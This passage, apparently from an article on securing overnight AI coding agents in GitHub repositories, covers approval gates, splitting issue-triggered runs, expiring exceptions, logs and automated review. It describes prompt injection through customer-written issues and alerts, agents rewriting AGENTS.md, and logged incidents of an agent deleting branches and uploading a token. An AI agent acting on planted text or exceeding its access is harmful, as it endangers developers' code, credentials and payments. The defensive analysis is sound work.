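A reviewer can still approve a harmful edit that looks like a routine upgrade. GitHub's deployment environments offer some protection against this. An environment is a deployment target, such as "production", with its own secrets and rules, and Microsoft notes that it can require an approval before a job continues. If the production keys are stored in an environment with that rule, merging a harmful workflow is not enough to give it access to them.

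The limits hinder workflow repairs more than the other jobs. Often the only real way to test a workflow is to run it, which the agent can't do. If its first fix is wrong, the developer finds out in the morning, and the agent doesn't try again until the next night. After three attempts, she could have fixed the file herself in less time than she spent reading the pull requests. It is probably better to do these repairs during the day, with the agent's help.

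### A run started by a stranger's issue

Cline's issue-sorting agent had far more privileges than it needed. Copilot automations don't run in public repositories, so a stranger opening an issue would be someone like a contractor who can read the code but not change it. By default, an issue from that person doesn't start an automation.

However, the default applies to the account that opened the issue. Suppose the company's support tool has write access to `payments` and turns customers' emails into issues. GitHub would treat those issues as events from a trusted account, although customers wrote the text. Similarly, a monitoring tool could start a Claude Code routine and pass it an alert that includes text from a user, since error messages often quote what a user typed. Clubic's *Claude AI*, a French guide to routines, lists new issues as another trigger.

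The safest arrangement is to split the work into two runs. The first reads the issue and suggests a label. It can't push, comment or use any connector, so planted text can do little except produce a bad label. The second run writes the fix, under the usual limits, and starts only after a developer has read the issue. She could start it by posting a comment that contains a chosen phrase, a trigger GitHub announced in *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026). GitHub also strips out text hidden in the issue's HTML comments, which she would not have seen on the page.

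A plausible issue can still mislead the developer into asking for a "fix" that removes a check on refunds, and somebody then has to catch the change at the merge. A wrong label could also leave a serious report at the bottom of the list for days. With these limits, a bug that a customer reports at midnight won't have a repair ready by morning. Issues from colleagues with write access can still be repaired overnight, because those issues can start the second run directly.

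### A change that spans two repositories

Suppose `payments` sends each refund to a mobile app in a field called `amount`, and the company wants to rename it `amount_cents`. The app's code is in another repository, `checkout-app`. The single-branch rule becomes a rule about pairs:

accept(repository, ref) ⇔ (repository, ref) ∈ {(`payments`, `refs/heads/rename-amount`), (`checkout-app`, `refs/heads/rename-amount`)}

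Copilot cloud agent can't work across several repositories in one session, because it has access only to the repository it is working in. GitHub's *Start Copilot cloud agent tasks via the REST API* (2026) suggests a script that starts a separate task in each repository. Each agent then has its own branch and sees only the code in its own repository. But the script's token has to be valid for all of the repositories, so it should be kept where no agent can read it.

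In one of Anthropic's examples, a merge in one library starts a Claude Code routine that makes the same change in a sister library written in another language. The routine could include both repositories, but the agent only needs to read the first and write to the second.

Two single-branch credentials in one session keep the agent off both `main` branches, but text planted in `checkout-app` can still influence what the agent writes in `payments`. If one repository is public, private code from the other can also end up in it. Separate sessions prevent this but require describing the change twice.

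The order of merges matters too, because git can't merge in two repositories at once. If `payments` renames the field first, the app stops showing refunds until its own change is merged and each customer installs the update. The usual solution takes three pull requests. The first makes `payments` send both names, the second switches the app to the new name, and the third removes the old name once hardly anyone uses the old app. Both sides work after each of the first two steps, but the agent's permissions don't enforce the order, so somebody has to remember it. An agent confined to one repository also can't test the two changes together, so a person or a separate workflow has to do it.

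### Exceptions that outlive their reason

Most of these jobs will eventually need an exception, such as permission to edit one protected file or push to a colleague's branch. The exception is easy to justify when it is granted, but it usually stays in place after the job is finished.

If a team grants exceptions at a steady rate and each lasts for a fixed time, the average number open at once is

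open exceptions = rate × lifetime

If a team grants two exceptions a month and each expires after seven days, one is open about half the time. Without an expiry date, 24 are open after a year and 48 after two, and by then people have forgotten what many of them were for.

Some tools already set an end date. Anthropic's "one-off" routines disable themselves after running, and `/ship` watches a pull request for at most seven days. But a nightly routine keeps its permissions until someone pauses, edits or deletes it. Systems for managing access to servers can avoid permanent permissions. Teleport's *Configure Automatic Reviews* describes rules that automatically grant temporary access when a request meets set conditions. Similarly, an agent could have permission to edit the dependency files only while the nightly job is running.

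An exception can expire at a bad time, such as a Saturday, and stop the dependency job. A developer annoyed by this will set the next expiry date five years away. A warning a few days before expiry helps, as does making renewal easy but not automatic.

Somebody other than the person who wants the exception should grant it, for the same reason that a requester's approval doesn't count at the merge. A file in the repository is a good place to record it. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a check on pull requests, describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each path. The check reads the policy from the default branch and applies the strictest rule that matches, so a pull request that loosens the policy must still satisfy the old version. The history shows who approved the change. Copilot automations have no such record, so teams using them have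 to keep their own list of exceptions.

### What logs can do

Removing an agent's access to `main` is prevention, because it reduces the set of changes the agent's permissions allow. Recording every push is detection, which helps people find out what the agent changed but doesn't reduce that set.

Saltzer and Schroeder call this compromise recording. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. They considered the idea less useful for computers, where a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can alter the records. An agent's log should therefore be somewhere the agent can't write to.

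Copilot cloud agent's work is fairly easy to trace. Each commit message links to the log of the session that produced it, and administrators can see those logs along with GitHub's audit events. Claude Code's routines commit under the developer's GitHub name and send chat messages from her account, so her colleagues can't tell from the name whether she wrote a message herself. They would have to ask her to check her list of sessions. A green status in that list means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error, so a session can show green even if the agent spent the night failing to install a library.

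How much a log helps depends on whether someone can undo the change, and how soon. Two incidents in Anthropic's log, the deleted branches and the uploaded GitHub token, differ in this respect. An engineer can recreate the branches from a record of where each one pointed, as long as the server still has the commits. She can cancel the token once she sees a record of the upload, but that is too late if somebody has already used it. Logging may also deter a dishonest employee who fears discovery, but it doesn't stop an agent that has misunderstood its task.

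A developer can use session logs to tighten an agent's limits. For example, if the nightly job has not used its chat connector in three months of sessions, the developer can remove the connector.

### Widen the limits, or improve the review?

Many developers would object that all this defeats the purpose. They wanted an agent that works while they sleep, and they wake up to a queue of drafts, unstarted tests and requests for permission. (Slow runs matter less. CapScope's tightest permissions more than doubled the average time per task, but at night nobody is waiting.)

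One answer is to widen the limits where the risk is low. Anthropic's Claude Code team does this for merging. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that a classifier reads each change and decides whether it needs approval from nobody, one person or two, although some paths always need a person. A summary on the Japanese technology site @IT, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, lists examples:

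| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | 0, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | 1 |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | 2 |

According to the company, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts rose by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), which is still a good result for twice the output. The team also relies on being able to switch off a new feature without releasing new code, but doing so wouldn't recover money that `payments` had already sent.

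Other teams can now buy much of this. In November, Anthropic released Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, repair and, through Claude Approvals, approve pull requests. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can reach `main` without human involvement if a team combines GitHub's auto-merge with a permissive policy. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode before they make the tool's approval a requirement. Since September, GitHub has also let administrators allow Copilot's code reviewer, a separate feature from the cloud agent, to approve pull requests, though this is off by default, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*.

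The classifier that sets the risk level can also be wrong. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every automated reviewer in Anthropic's process is the same model that wrote the code. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. One person's projects don't establish a general rate, but 57% is high enough that a team should try the experiment on its own code. The risk categories also need care. If a team lets documentation merge unread and `AGENTS.md` counts as documentation, an agent can change the instructions that every later agent will load.

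The other answer is to keep the limits fixed and improve review. Anthropic took this position when it launched its review tool. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes review as a bottleneck, with output per engineer up 200% in a year and many pull requests only skimmed. With the tool, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and Anthropic left approval to people. A reviewer who starts with a short list of verified bugs can focus on requirements the tool wasn't given, such as the rule that refunds round down. However, more comments don't prove that more bugs were caught, and this approach doesn't shorten the morning queue.

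The two answers conflict only over the merge. In the four jobs above, most of the lost work comes from waiting for a person to merge a change, approve a workflow run or read an issue. Hardly any comes from limiting agents to one branch, and none from their lack of deployment keys. A team that wants its agents to do more overnight should start by letting them merge changes that are easy to undo, such as corrections to the user manual, while keeping the limits on branches and credentials. The nightly dependency update in `payments` should not be among the first changes they merge, even though it changes only a version number.
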